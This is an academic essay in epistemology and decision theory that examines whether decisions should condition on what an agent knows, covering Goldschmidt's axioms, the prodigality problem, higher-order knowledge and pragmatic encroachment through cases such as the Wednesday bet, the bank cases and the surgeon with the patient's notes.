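Defenders of the theory often say that the knowledge norm supports it, but Goldschmidt points out that nobody had formally derived the theory from the norm. The norm limits the premises an agent may use, which doesn't by itself establish that the agent must maximise expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. He tries to connect the two with axioms about how an agent's preferences should depend on its knowledge. The axioms don't involve probability or utility, so we can judge them by whether they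 describe good reasoning.

The framework starts from a set of possible states. Suppose that only three questions matter: whether it snowed in Jerusalem in 2013, whether Vivaldi wrote music for the mandolin, and whether the Celtics will win this year's NBA finals. The possible combinations of answers give eight states. An agent that knows only that it snowed can rule out four. The remaining four make up its *ken*, Goldschmidt's word for the set of states compatible with everything the agent knows. The ken shrinks to two states if the agent learns that Vivaldi did write for the mandolin, and it grows if the agent forgets about the snow.

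An action assigns an outcome to each state. For each possible ken, the agent has a preference ordering over all the actions, and seven axioms govern these orderings:

- K1: whatever the agent knows, it can compare any two actions, and its preferences are transitive (if it prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, it prefers *a* to *c*).
- K2: if the agent can divide its ken into cases and would prefer the same action whichever case it knew to be the true one, it already prefers that action.
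- K3: the agent's ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on what it knows.
- P4: if the agent would rather bet on one event than on another, it would do so whatever the prize.
- P5: the agent isn't indifferent between all actions.
- P6: if the agent prefers one action to another, it can divide the states so finely that changing either action's outcome in any one part wouldn't reverse the preference.
- K7: if two actions have the same outcome in every state in the agent's ken, it is indifferent between them.

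The P axioms come from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics*. Goldschmidt applies them only to an agent whose ken still contains every state.

His theorem is that the seven axioms hold if and only if a single utility function and a single prior P account for all the orderings. An agent that has ruled out nothing maximises expected utility under P. An agent with ken *E* maximises expected utility under P(· | *E*), with the same utilities. The theory also covers forgetting. The agent always conditions the original prior on its current ken, so a fact's probability can fall below 1 again when the agent no longer knows it. The theory does not cover kens that had a prior probability of 0.

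The proof relies mainly on K2 and K7. Suppose an agent would prefer *a* to *b* if it knew *E*. Now change both actions so that their outcomes match wherever *E* is false. By K7, these changes make no difference to an agent that knows *E*, and an agent that knows *E* is false is indifferent between the changed actions. By K2, an agent that doesn't know whether *E* is true must then prefer the changed *a* to the changed *b*. So the agent's preferences before it learns *E* determine what it should prefer afterward, and conditional probabilities describe exactly this relation.

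The other axioms are about as plausible as their counterparts in Savage's theory. K3 can still hold for someone who prefers running to swimming until she learns that she has a knee problem. Running without pain and running with pain are different outcomes, and her ranking of these needn't change.

### When ignorance makes no difference

Savage gave the classic example of the reasoning behind K2. A businessman is thinking of buying a property, and he considers the outcome of the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican was going to win. So he should buy, even though he doesn't know who will win.

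Savage kept knowledge out of his axiom because he would have needed further axioms about knowledge to make it mathematically useful. Goldschmidt puts knowledge back in the epistemic sure-thing principle, which fits the knowledge norm well. The businessman has fewer facts available as reasons than he would have if he knew the winner, but the missing facts can't matter if he would buy knowing the winner, whoever it was.

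The principle fails when knowledge changes what an action is like. Goldschmidt takes his example from Aumann, Hart and Perry. A reader would enjoy a certain book if she knew that A wrote it, because she would connect it with A's other books. She would also enjoy it if she knew that B wrote it. But if she knows only that one of them did, the book will mean less to her and she would rather watch television. With invented values, her choice looks like this:

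| | A wrote it, and she knows | A wrote it, and she doesn't know | B wrote it, and she knows | B wrote it, and she doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Watch television | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Her preferences are reasonable, but they violate K2. She would read if she knew that the author was A, and also if she knew that it was B, so K2 requires her to read now. Standard decision theory permits her preferences because it compares the values in the columns where she is ignorant, and television is better in those columns.

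Knowledge-based decision theory can't use this table as it stands. One column represents the proposition that A wrote the book and she doesn't know it. She could never know this proposition, because she would then know that A wrote the book, which would make the proposition false. So it can't be one of the kens that the axioms order. Goldschmidt suggests that the theory may have to be restricted to decisions whose outcomes don't depend on what the agent knows. That restriction would allow most purchases of property but exclude many decisions about surprises and secrets.

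### The Wednesday bet

K7 sounds even more innocent than K2. If an agent knows that two actions will have the same outcome, it seems to have no reason to prefer either. But consider a woman who knows that it is Wednesday and can choose between these offers:

| | It is Wednesday | It isn't Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Safe offer | Ice cream | Ice cream |
| Deadly offer | Ice cream | She dies tomorrow morning |
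| Deadly offer with a dollar | Ice cream and $1 | She dies tomorrow morning |

Her ken contains only states in which it is Wednesday. The safe offer and the plain deadly offer have the same outcome in all of them, so K7 requires her to be indifferent. She can't use the second column to break the tie, because it has probability 0 for her. As Goldschmidt notes, K7 and K2 together also require her to prefer the deadly offer with a dollar to the safe one.

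Most people would think her reckless for taking the deadly offer, and ordinary decision theory can explain why. Suppose her credence that it is Wednesday is 0.999999. Then accepting the offer for a dollar is a mistake if she values her life at more than about a million dollars. Goldschmidt accepts that there is a sense in which she should be indifferent, since she does know what day it is. But he also finds the deadly offer objectionably reckless, or at least thinks rationality doesn't require her to treat it as equally good.

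The difficulty affects every theory that gives all known facts probability 1. Philosophers call it the prodigality problem, because such theories encourage people to risk everything on what they know. Hawthorne and Stanley consider the objection that these theories lead to scepticism. There seem to be hardly any ordinary facts that people should bet on whatever the odds and stakes. If people should bet that way on everything they know, then they know hardly anything. One reply is that she loses her knowledge when she gets the deadly offer, because so much is now at stake. On the other main replies, she keeps it.

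### Knowing without knowing that one knows

These replies rely on the claim that a person can know something without being in a position to know that she knows it. Suppose a hiker judges by eye that a tree is at least 10 metres tall, and her eyesight is accurate only to within a metre. Suppose also that she knows this only if she would still have been right had the tree been up to a metre shorter. Then she knows that the tree is at least 10 metres tall only if it is at least 11. She knows that she knows this only if she would still have known it had the tree been up to a metre shorter, so the tree must be at least 12 metres tall. If it is 11.5 metres tall, she knows that it is at least 10, but she doesn't know that she knows.

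The argument assumes that knowledge requires a margin for error, which some philosophers deny. If knowledge does require one, each further level of knowledge needs another metre. The woman with the ice cream may be in a similar position. She remembers yesterday's Tuesday meeting correctly, but on other mornings she could easily have a similar memory and be wrong. Hawthorne and Stanley say that a good case of knowledge comes with similar bad cases, in which the person lacks knowledge but, for all she knows, has it.

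They use this to argue that their opponents face the same problem. Suppose that someone is completely certain that she feels cold but is unable to know that she does. A contract will pay her a cent if she feels cold and kill ten children if she doesn't. Her credence of 1 implies that she should accept, which seems as bad as accepting the deadly offer. The comparison is fair, but it requires a credence of exactly 1, and a Bayesian can reply that people are seldom that certain of anything. The matching reply for a defender of the knowledge-based theory would be that people seldom know what day it is, which would remove much of the reason for basing a theory on knowledge.

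The same distinction applies to people who know something but still feel unsure of it. Hawthorne and Stanley consider the objection that someone who is less than fully certain should use a probability below 1. They reply with the coffee pot case, saying it is far from clear that the anxious man ought to go back and check. They see some merit in the view that he shouldn't treat his anxiety as a reason to return, though they would excuse him if he did.

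This seems right about baseless anxiety, but the woman's doubt about the day may have a basis. She may remember that she has mixed up Wednesday and Thursday before, and those mistakes bear on how reliable she is. On the knowledge-based theory, even facts like these can't bring the probability that it is Wednesday below 1 as long as she still knows that it is. The coffee pot example therefore helps much less with her case than with the anxious man's.

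### Right acts and dangerous habits

According to Goldschmidt, Williamson replies to such cases by separating what decision theory requires from good cognitive habits. On his view, decision theory requires the woman who knows that it is Wednesday to be indifferent between the safe offer and the plain deadly one, but a person with good habits would still prefer the safe offer.

Hawthorne and Stanley give a similar reply in terms of epistemic character. They draw a comparison with ethics, where people sometimes do the right thing but show a trait that will predictably get them into trouble. Someone who accepts the deadly offer when she knows what day it is would presumably also accept it on a morning when she is mistaken and can't tell. Her choice shows a dangerous disposition even if it is correct. On this view, people who call her reckless are right about her character and are mistaken only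 if they think this is a criticism of her choice.

The reply explains much of why the choice looks bad. It also lets us assess habits with the theory's own probabilities, because knowing that today is Wednesday doesn't rule out mistakes on other days. If she is wrong on one such morning in a million, a habit of accepting will earn her a dollar at a time but eventually kill her.

But suppose she knows that nobody will ever make her such an offer again. Then there are no future mistakes to count against accepting, and the theory still requires her to prefer the dollar. Most people would still refuse because they might be wrong about this Wednesday, and it is hard to believe that their refusal is only a mistake produced by a good habit.

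### Asking for more knowledge as the stakes rise

Schulz's *Decisions and Higher-Order Knowledge* (2017) changes the theory so that known facts lose their probability of 1 in risky situations. As Goldschmidt describes the proposal, the agent conditions on everything it knows when the stakes are low, but as the stakes rise, it conditions only on facts for which it has some degree of higher-order knowledge, such as knowing that it knows them.

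If the tree is 11.5 metres tall, the hiker knows that it is at least 10. She may take that as given when she bets a friend a drink, but perhaps not when she is about to cut the tree down and use it to cross a ten-metre gorge. For the gorge, she might need to know that she knows, which would require a taller tree. Requiring higher-order knowledge therefore means requiring a wider margin against error, which seems sensible when a mistake would be worse.

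The woman with the ice cream can then refuse the deadly offer and still know that it is Wednesday. If she lacks the higher-order knowledge that a risk of death requires, Wednesday gets a probability below 1, so the second column affects her decision again and the safe offer is the better choice.

The proposal has to explain how many levels of knowledge each stake requires. Once an agent reaches the required level, the fact's probability also returns to 1, and she should again accept the bet for any reward, however small. Hawthorne and Stanley observe that even a person who knows a fact and knows that she knows it may be disposed to act badly in nearby cases. They leave open whether such a flaw always means that she lacks knowledge at some higher level. If it doesn't, no number of levels will exclude every reckless bet.

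Williamson has also used higher-order knowledge to explain why people tend to deny that someone with a lot at stake knows the relevant fact. On this account, the person knows the fact but doesn't know that she knows it, and people overlook the difference. *Against the Iterated Knowledge Account of High-Stakes Cases* (2017) argues against this explanation. The account seems to need some evidence that ordinary speakers keep track of higher-order knowledge. But they criticise a surgeon by saying that he didn't know, and hardly ever by saying that he didn't know that he knew.

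Greco denies that known facts have probability 1. He argues that giving them probability 1 leads to implausible conclusions about rational choice when combined with Bayesian decision theory, and he rejects three ways of avoiding those conclusions. The first is to blame decision theory. The second appeals to contextualism, on which the standard for "knowing" varies with the speaker's context. The third appeals to sensitive invariantism, on which whether a person knows something can depend on her own practical situation. He thinks his view keeps much of what is attractive in these responses.

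Changing the decision rule seems unlikely to help with the Wednesday case. The theory of ambiguity that Rich applies to the umbrella helps when an agent knows only a range of probabilities. But if the agent's knowledge has excluded the states in which it isn't Wednesday, the range for Wednesday contains only 1, and the worst case also leaves out her death.

### Knowledge from evidence that could mislead

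Probability 1 causes trouble even when nobody's life is at stake. Comesaña, in *A Note on Knowledge-First Decision Theory and Practical Adequacy*, considers a traveller who knows from past statistics and other evidence that train A will leave on time. Her evidence supports this to degree 0.903, so it leaves open an accident further up the line. She must arrive on time, and an Uber would get her there but costs much more than the train. Comesaña stipulates that her preferences make the Uber the better choice at 0.903. Suppose, to fill in the numbers, that these are her values:

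| | Train A is on time | Train A is late |
|---|---|---|
| Train A | 100 | 0 |
| Uber | 95 | 95 |

If the train has a 0.903 probability of being on time, taking it has an expected utility of 90.3, so she should take the Uber. But if she knows that the train will be on time, then on the knowledge-based theory she should ignore the possibility that it will be late. The train then has a utility of 100 and the Uber 95, so she should take the train.

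Comesaña thinks this is clearly wrong, and he explains the error by distinguishing two bodies of evidence. Her *basing evidence* is the statistics and other facts from which she inferred that the train would be on time. Her *total evidence*, if evidence is everything she knows, also includes that conclusion. The conclusion has probability 1 given her total evidence, because any proposition guarantees itself. So once she knows the conclusion by inference, its probability rises from 0.903 to 1, although she has learned nothing more about the train. Comesaña says this artificially inflates the probability, and that decisions should use the probability given the basing evidence.

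A defender could deny that support of 0.903 is enough for knowledge. That seems reasonable here, since many people wouldn't claim to know that a train will be on time if about one in ten is late. But the same conflict can arise whenever evidence leaves any room for error. If the support were 0.9999, for example, an Uber worth 99.995 would produce it. To avoid the conflict entirely, the defender would have to say that nobody gains knowledge from evidence that could mislead, which would mean that people know very little about the future.

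Comesaña suggests a repair on which knowledge requires what he calls practical adequacy. A proposition is practically adequate for a person if her rational credence in it is high enough to make it rational for her to act as if it were true. The traveller then doesn't know that the train will be on time, because at a credence of 0.903 she shouldn't act as if it will be. Her decision table therefore still includes the possibility that the train is late, and the theory correctly implies that she should take the Uber. Comesaña doesn't commit himself to this requirement, and he notes its awkward consequence that she would have *known* the train would be on time if punctuality had mattered less to her.

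The repair prevents the theory from going wrong, but it also leaves ordinary decision theory to determine what the agent should do. To find out whether a proposition is practically adequate, we need to calculate expected utility using her rational credence, with the doubt still included. In the train case, this calculation already shows that she should take the Uber, and the knowledge-based calculation that follows gives the same answer.

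### Whether the theory has a purpose

Fassio and Gao take this kind of worry much further. Supporters say the theory is a sensible middle way because it doesn't let people act on wild opinions, as purely subjective theories do, and doesn't judge their choices by facts they had no way of knowing. Fassio and Gao argue that it has the drawbacks of both alternatives and the advantages of neither.

The case of the missing keys is meant to show that a theory that gives known facts probability one can recommend irrational actions. Grace remembers leaving her keys somewhere in the dining room. She looks straight at the table, where they are in plain view, but forms no belief about them and keeps searching elsewhere. So she doesn't know that the keys are on the table, and given what she does know, they are no more likely to be there than anywhere else in the room. Her search is therefore acceptable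 under the theory, although the rational thing to do is to pick up the keys.

One possible answer is to use everything she is *in a position* to know. Fassio and Gao object that a person can be in a position to know one set of facts that makes *p* 90 per cent likely, and another that makes it 10 per cent likely, without being in a position to know both sets together. There would then be no single probability for her to use. Fassio and Gao admit, however, that philosophers disagree about whether Grace is irrational. People who think she responds sensibly to what she believes won't find the case troubling.

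Another of their examples, which adapts one by Julien Dutant, is about guidance. Someone wants a chocolate bar and remembers seeing one in the kitchen and another in the living room. The living room is nearer. The bar in the kitchen is still there, so he knows that there is one in the kitchen. But his partner has come home early and eaten the other, so he doesn't know that there is one in the living room, though this is 99 per cent likely given what he knows. A bar is worth 101 to him, and the longer walk to the kitchen costs 1. The calculations are:

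- Kitchen: 101 − 1 = 100
- Living room: 0.99 × 101 = 99.99

So the theory implies that he should go to the kitchen. But the two memories seem equally good to him, and he sees no reason to walk further, so he could follow the theory only by accident. Defenders can repeat that every norm is sometimes hard to follow. Fassio and Gao reply that standards based on a person's own outlook are hard to follow much less often, which seems right.

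Problems of this kind can arise even when the person knows everything he needs. In a variation on a well-known case, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and floodwater is rising. A rescuer can block one shaft, which saves all the miners if they are in it and kills them all if they aren't, or block neither, which saves nine. He knows facts that make it 99 per cent likely that the miners are in shaft A, but he has no time to work out what these facts imply. Under the theory, he should block shaft A, because this saves an expected 9.9 miners. But as far as he can tell, the miners might be in either shaft, and the responsible choice is to block neither. Goldschmidt's framework cannot represent his difficulty, because it assumes that agents know everything that follows from what they know.

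Fassio and Gao also argue that the theory doesn't explain the ordinary criticisms that made the knowledge norm attractive. In their variation of the lottery example, Naoko has a ticket with one chance in 10,000 of winning $4,000. Selling it for 50 cents still seems unreasonable, but the ticket is worth only 40 cents on average, so she should sell according to the knowledge-based theory. This objection isn't very strong, because any theory that maximises expected money has the same implication, and the ordinary reaction may be mistaken. But as Fassio and Gao point out, if the reaction is mistaken, it can't support the theory either.

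Their prison case is more serious. Ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nothing distinguishes the innocent one. In this example, punishing a guilty prisoner has value 1, punishing an innocent one −100, letting a guilty one go −1, and letting an innocent one go 0. Punishing a prisoner picked at random therefore has an expected value of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, while letting him go has an expected value of −0.99. The theory implies that the jurors should punish him, although they don't know that he is guilty and most people think they shouldn't convict him on the statistics alone.

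A defender could say that punishing someone without knowing that he is guilty is wrong in itself, apart from the risk to the innocent, and could lower the value of punishment accordingly. But then the outcome depends on what the jurors know, as it did for the reader and her book. Goldschmidt suggests leaving such decisions out of the theory.

Hawthorne and Stanley have a better answer. They use decision theory to evaluate actions and the knowledge norm to evaluate reasons, so Naoko may be right to sell even if she reasons badly. Fassio and Gao respond that the knowledge norm then explains everything worth explaining. They think a separate knowledge-based theory is unnecessary, because people can use known probabilities as reasons, and that nobody has yet given a good rationale for adopting one.

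They are too quick to call decision theory unnecessary. A list of known reasons doesn't determine how to weigh a 40 per cent chance of rain against the nuisance of carrying an umbrella, so the norm needs some decision theory. It is harder to explain why that theory should condition on *knowledge*. Goldschmidt's axioms are the most careful answer so far, but almost nothing in his proof depends on kens being about knowledge. If a ken were the set of states compatible with everything the agent is certain of, the mathematics would be the same, and K7 would no longer require the woman with the ice cream to ignore a doubt that she still has.

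## Whether high stakes take knowledge away

One reply to the Wednesday bet is that the woman stops knowing what day it is once her life depends on being right. This reply applies pragmatic encroachment, the view that what an agent knows depends partly on what it stands to lose by being wrong. If this view is correct, an agent may take anything it knows as given, because it stops knowing a fact when relying on that fact would be reckless.

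Weatherson motivates the view with a cook planning dinner for friends. She has to start from some facts, such as what is in the kitchen and what her friends like. If knowledge required absolute certainty, she would know almost nothing that could help her. If it required some fixed lower level, her evidence that a friend isn't allergic to peanuts might just reach that level, but she still shouldn't rely on it, because a mistake could kill him. Weatherson therefore lets the required level vary with how much a correct answer matters and how hard it would be to find out more. Philosophers long discussed views of this kind far more than they endorsed them, but Weatherson counts about as many defenders in a single recent year as in the first fifteen years after 2002.

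### The bank cases

The standard examples come from Keith DeRose and are described in Brown (2008), *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*. On a Friday, DeRose goes to deposit some cheques and finds a long queue at the bank. He went there two weeks ago and correctly believes that it is open on Saturdays. In the low-stakes case, it hardly matters when he deposits the cheques, so he can sensibly rely on the bank being open tomorrow and come back then. In the high-stakes case, he will be in serious trouble if the cheques aren't in his account before Monday. His evidence is the same, but now he should go in and check the opening hours.

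The argument for pragmatic encroachment runs as follows:

1. An agent that knows *p* may take *p* as given in any choice that depends on *p*.
2. In the high-stakes case, DeRose may not take it as given that the bank will be open on Saturday.
3. So in the high-stakes case, he doesn't know that it will be open.
4. In the low-stakes case, he does know this.
5. The two cases differ only in what he would lose if the bank were closed.
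6. So whether he knows depends partly on what he would lose.

Premise 1 is the sufficiency direction of the knowledge norm. Premise 2 is hard to deny, and sceptics reject premise 4. In Brown's version of the argument, premise 4 follows from the necessity direction of the norm, which says that one may rely on a claim only if one knows it. DeRose may rely on the bank's being open, so he knows that it is open. Brown thinks the necessity direction is false, but a defender of premise 4 can appeal to common sense instead.

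What people say about the cases has several possible explanations, so the argument starts from what DeRose may do instead. "I know that it's open" sounds right when he says it in the low-stakes case and wrong in the high-stakes case. A contextualist like DeRose can explain this by saying that "know" expresses a more demanding standard in the second conversation. Other philosophers think that he would be speaking truly both times but would mislead his wife the second time, or that people misjudge one of the cases. On explanations of these last two kinds, he knows in both cases or in neither. As Brown notes, the knowledge norm would give defenders of encroachment a general argument against such explanations.

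### Matching preferences

Hawthorne and Stanley report that Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath proposed in 2002 that anyone who knows *p* should be able to act as if *p* is true without going wrong. But a person who knows *p* may have good reason to pretend that *p* is false, so the refined version is about preferences instead. If an agent knows *p*, it is rational for the agent to prefer one option to another if and only if that preference is rational on the assumption that *p* is true.

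Some invented numbers show how the principle applies to the bank. Suppose the probability that it will be open on Saturday is 0.95. Queueing today costs DeRose 5 in time and annoyance, and a quick visit on Saturday costs 1. If he waits and the bank is closed, he loses 10 in the low-stakes case and 1,000 in the high-stakes case. His expected costs are:

| | Queue today | Wait until Saturday | Wait, assuming the bank will be open |
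|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 5 | 1.45 | 1 |
| High stakes | 5 | 50.95 | 1 |

If we assume that the bank will be open, he should wait in both cases. In the low-stakes case he should wait even without that assumption, so his preferences with and without it match, and he may well know that the bank will be open. In the high-stakes case he should queue if we don't make the assumption, so his preferences don't match, and the principle implies that he doesn't know.

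The probability is 0.95 throughout, because Fantl and McGrath allow a person to know something with a probability below 1. In a more extreme case from Hawthorne and Stanley, someone's evidence makes *p* 0.7 probable, and she faces a choice in which her preferences don't match. Later, without new evidence, her preferences match in every choice she faces. If *p* is true and nothing else prevents her from knowing it, she has come to know it.

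But matching preferences aren't enough for knowledge. In *Knowledge, Bets and Interests*, Weatherson (2012) describes a gambler called Luc who can bet $10 on number 28 at roulette and win $400. Luc values extra money less the more he has, so a win would benefit him only about 36.5 times as much as a loss would hurt him. The odds against him are 37 to 1, so he ought to decline, by a narrow margin. He also ought to decline on the assumption that 28 won't come up, which is true but which he doesn't know. Weatherson adds that a decision table with no column for winning would badly misrepresent Luc's situation, since he ought to accept a bet of $1 against $40.

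### Crossing out columns

Weatherson defends a version of premise 1 that he calls Knowledge Allows Exclusion. Under this rule, a chooser may leave out of a decision table any possibility that she knows is not the case. His main argument for the rule uses a textbook game based on a 1929 paper by the economist Harold Hotelling.

Two ice-cream sellers each choose one of five places along a beach, without seeing the other's choice. There are two customers at each place, and each buys one ice cream from the nearer seller. If the sellers are equally near, one customer goes to each. The table gives one seller's sales, and her rival makes the rest of the ten:

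| Her place | Rival at 1 | Rival at 2 | Rival at 3 | Rival at 4 | Rival at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

She can reason as follows:

1. Place 2 sells more than place 1 wherever the rival goes, so no rational seller chooses place 1. For the same reason, no rational seller chooses place 5, because place 4 always sells more.
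2. She knows that her rival is rational and knows the payoffs, so she knows that he won't be at place 1 or place 5. She crosses out those two columns.
3. In the remaining columns, place 3 sells 6, 5 and 6, while places 2 and 4 each sell 5, 4 and 5. So she goes to place 3.

She couldn't reach the last step from the full table. If the rival were at place 1, she would sell 8 ice creams from place 2 and only 7 from place 3, so place 3 isn't better in every column until she crosses some columns out. Weatherson argues that without the exclusion principle, knowing that the rival won't be at place 1 wouldn't entitle her to cross out that column. He thinks this knowledge clearly does entitle her to, and nothing seems special about this game, so he concludes that the principle holds in general.

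He also points out that the number of rounds of crossing out the sellers can do depends on how much they know about each other. On a beach with seven places, they need two rounds to get to the middle. If each knows only that the other is rational and knows the payoffs, each can cross out places 1 and 7 for the rival, and so won't choose 2 or 6 herself. Both will therefore choose a place from 3 to 5, but neither can work this out about the other. To do the second round, each also has to know that the other has this knowledge.

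But a seller who maximises expected sales can reach the same answer without crossing out any columns. She sells one more ice cream at place 3 than at place 2 unless the rival is at place 1, in which case she sells one fewer. Place 3 is therefore better than place 2 if the probability that he is at place 1 is below a half, and it is likewise better than place 4 if he is unlikely to be at place 5. So crossing out the columns is harmless here, where a mistake would lose her one sale. But if she would lose her truck by choosing place 3 when the rival is at place 1, it is much less obvious that she may cross out that column just because she knows he is rational. Weatherson can accept this, since on his view, if she may not cross it out, she doesn't know that he won't be there.

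We couldn't use a fixed probability threshold to decide which possibilities to ignore. Weatherson ignores a 1-in-500 chance of a shower when he plans for a sunny day, but about one house in 500 has a fire each year, and it would be absurd to ignore that risk when buying insurance.

In his 2012 paper, Weatherson uses the principle to argue for encroachment. Barry hears his favourite musician, Beth, playing in the park outside. A genie offers him a bet that pays $10 if the musician is Beth and brings a thousand years of torture if she isn't. If Barry still knows that it is Beth, he may leave the column where it isn't Beth out of his decision table, and then accepting is better than declining. But accepting would be extremely irrational, so either he has lost his knowledge or he never had it. The argument assumes only that, in a simple bet that affects nobody else, a person may choose an option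 that is better in every column of a correct table, which is a much weaker assumption than premise 1.

### Long odds and cheap checks

Defenders of encroachment usually say that high stakes take knowledge away, but this doesn't explain every reckless bet. In one of Brown's examples, Liz knows that she was born in England. Someone offers her a bet that pays a million millionths of a penny if she was, and costs her £3 if she wasn't. She has very little at stake, but accepting would still be irrational. Hawthorne and Stanley concede that stakes can't explain why, and that a defender who relies only on stakes has to say that Liz ought to accept.

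Weatherson looks at the odds instead. Suppose a risky option is better than a safe one by *G* if *p* is true and worse by *L* if *p* is false. The risk is worth taking only if

probability of *p* ÷ probability of not-*p* > *L* ÷ *G*

A very large *L* makes this condition hard to meet, but so does a very small *G*. In Weatherson's example, Darja read in a reliable book yesterday that Franz Ferdinand was assassinated on 28 June 1914. A quiz offers her $50 for the correct date and lets her look it up first. If looking it up takes effort worth a cent to her (a figure added here), answering from memory gains her a cent and risks $49.99. She should answer from memory only if the probability that she is right is above 0.9998. Weatherson concludes that if it is lower, she doesn't know the date, even though she remembers it correctly.

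In Weatherson's central example, a player called Anisa chooses one of two sentences and says whether it is true. She wins $50 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. The red sentence is that two plus two equals four. The blue sentence is that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, which she read in a reliable history book last night. Choosing the blue sentence would be irrational, because it adds a risk and gains her nothing. If she knew the date, she would know that she could win $50 either way, and the blue sentence would be as good a choice as the red one. So Weatherson infers that she doesn't know the date while she is playing.

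He starts from the judgement that her choice would be irrational, not from an intuition about what she knows. This matters because critics, including Michael Blome-Tillmann, and Feltz and Zarpentine, object that encroachment is counterintuitive or doesn't match the judgements of non-experts. Weatherson replies that cases like Barry's are too hard for snap judgements about knowledge to be reliable. The reply is reasonable, but it applies equally to the intuitions that made the bank cases seem to support encroachment.

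Replacing stakes with odds also makes knowledge easy to lose. On Weatherson's view, a shopper who could lift the lid of an egg carton doesn't know that the eggs are unbroken until he looks, even in a shop that hardly ever sells broken ones. Anyone who wants encroachment to protect ordinary knowledge may find this hard to accept, since people can quickly check many of the things they take themselves to know.

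### The surgeon and the notes

Brown tests premise 1 with a case in which somebody seems to know a fact but shouldn't rely on it yet. A surgeon examines a patient whose left kidney is diseased, and plans to remove it that afternoon. A student shadowing her sees her reading the patient's notes with the patient already anaesthetised on the table, and wonders whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate before checking, given what it would be like to remove the wrong one.

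The nurse's answer sounds quite natural, and if it is true, premise 1 is false. In a similar case, a lecturer remembers from that morning's exam meeting that a student has passed, and tells her so. A colleague objects that the lecturer should have had the pass list in front of her. When the lecturer protests that she knew, the colleague replies that this isn't the point, since they can't risk giving out a wrong result.

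A defender of encroachment will say the surgeon no longer knows which kidney is diseased when she is about to operate. Brown objects that nobody can defend premise 1 this way and also use it to argue for encroachment. Brown allows that someone could offer premise 1 and encroachment together as the best explanation of all the cases. But then the nurse's answer is evidence against them, because the nurse says the surgeon knows when the stakes are highest.

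Another response is that the danger makes the surgeon lose her belief, perhaps without lowering her credence. It might, but we can stipulate that she still believes it is the left kidney. And if high stakes took away belief, that would explain the bank cases without the stakes affecting what knowledge requires. Someone could also say that she knows which kidney it is without knowing that she knows. Brown thinks this is plausible only when knowledge is borderline, and the surgeon's isn't, since she has examined the patient carefully and seen the test results.

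According to the reply about dangerous habits, the surgeon could correctly operate at once, but doing so would show a flaw of character. Brown thinks this reply undermines itself. The habit is a flaw only if she could easily be mistaken, and in that case she doesn't know. If mistakes are rare enough for her to know, it is hard to see what is wrong with the habit. Crossing a road when it looks clear occasionally leads to disaster, but nobody thinks the habit is a vice. This comparison isn't quite fair, because people need to cross roads, while a surgeon who skips the notes saves only a minute or two. If a habit gains almost nothing, even a rare disaster can make it a bad one. Hawthorne and Stanley also note that the mistakes may be about other things the person believes in a similar way, so the surgeon's habit could endanger other patients even if she is very unlikely to be wrong about this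 one.

### Reasons that may not be enough

Hawthorne and Stanley distinguish what it is rational to do from what a person may treat as a reason, and this suggests a different reply. The surgeon may treat the fact that the left kidney is diseased as a reason for removing it, but she may still not have enough reason to operate before checking. Similarly, someone who knows that a house is cheap may treat this as a reason to buy it but have better reasons not to.

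If the surgeon takes it as given that the left kidney is the diseased one, it is hard to say what reason she has to check the notes. The obvious reason is that she might otherwise remove the healthy kidney, but she has left out that possibility, so reading the notes only delays the operation. She might have another reason, such as a hospital rule that surgeons must always check, but the nurse doesn't mention a rule. The nurse's reason is how bad it would be to remove the wrong kidney.

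A defender could say that treating a fact as a reason is weaker than taking it as given. The surgeon could then count the fact in favour of operating while giving some weight to the chance that she is wrong. This reading fits what the nurse says, but it removes the support for encroachment, because in the high-stakes bank case DeRose could know that the bank will be open, count this in favour of waiting, and still decide to queue. The reading also conflicts with the decision theory that Hawthorne and Stanley favour, in which everything the surgeon knows has probability 1.

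### Knowledge that comes and goes

If the genie's offer takes away Barry's knowledge, he presumably gets it back when the genie withdraws the offer, even though he has learned nothing new about the musician. Crispin Wright, whom Weatherson quotes, considers it absurd that someone could gain knowledge without further investigation, simply because the matter has become less important to him. Wright also objects to the idea that two people with the same evidence could differ in what they know only because their practical interests differ.

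If the customer behind DeRose has the same evidence about Saturday opening but nothing urgent to deposit, encroachment implies that in the high-stakes case she knows the bank will be open and he doesn't. But as Brown notes, it seems wrong for someone with a lot at stake to say that a person like her knows. Jason Stanley replies that people shouldn't let their own practical situation affect how they judge the rationality of someone in a different one. Brown points out that this reply relies on a connection between knowledge and practical reasoning, so without the knowledge norm Stanley needs another reason to discount the sense that the statement is wrong.

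Weatherson accepts both consequences that Wright identifies and argues that other theories have similar ones. In one example, Charlotte reads on her Kindle that a court acquitted Henriette Caillaux of murder in July 1914, which is true. The next day, every other Kindle receives a faulty edition that contradicts this, but a network failure keeps it off hers. She reads the passage again and is still right, but only by luck, so she no longer knows. The day after that, all the Kindles receive a corrected edition. She checks once more and knows again, although she has read the same information each time.

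Charlotte's case is a good example of knowledge changing while the evidence stays much the same. But the faulty edition made it easier for Charlotte to be wrong, whereas the genie's offer doesn't make Barry any more likely to be wrong about the musician. Weatherson doubts that there is a good way to separate factors connected with truth from other factors, and he notes that a person's interests can affect whether she is right by luck. For example, someone who reads only electronic books couldn't easily have been misled by a misprinted history book in a bookshop. But her preference makes a difference because it protects her from a mistake.

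On Weatherson's view, Barry loses his knowledge if he merely starts wondering whether it would be rational to take such a bet, even if nobody offers him one. Similarly, Anisa can't use the date of the battle as a premise while she is asking how likely her history book is to be wrong about it. Weatherson compares this with criminal trials, because some courts exclude evidence from an illegal search when they try the person whose rights the police violated but admit it when they try somebody else. The comparison helps explain why the premises people may use could depend on the question they are asking. But it doesn't show that what people *know* depends on the question, because a judge can exclude a document without denying that anyone knows its contents.

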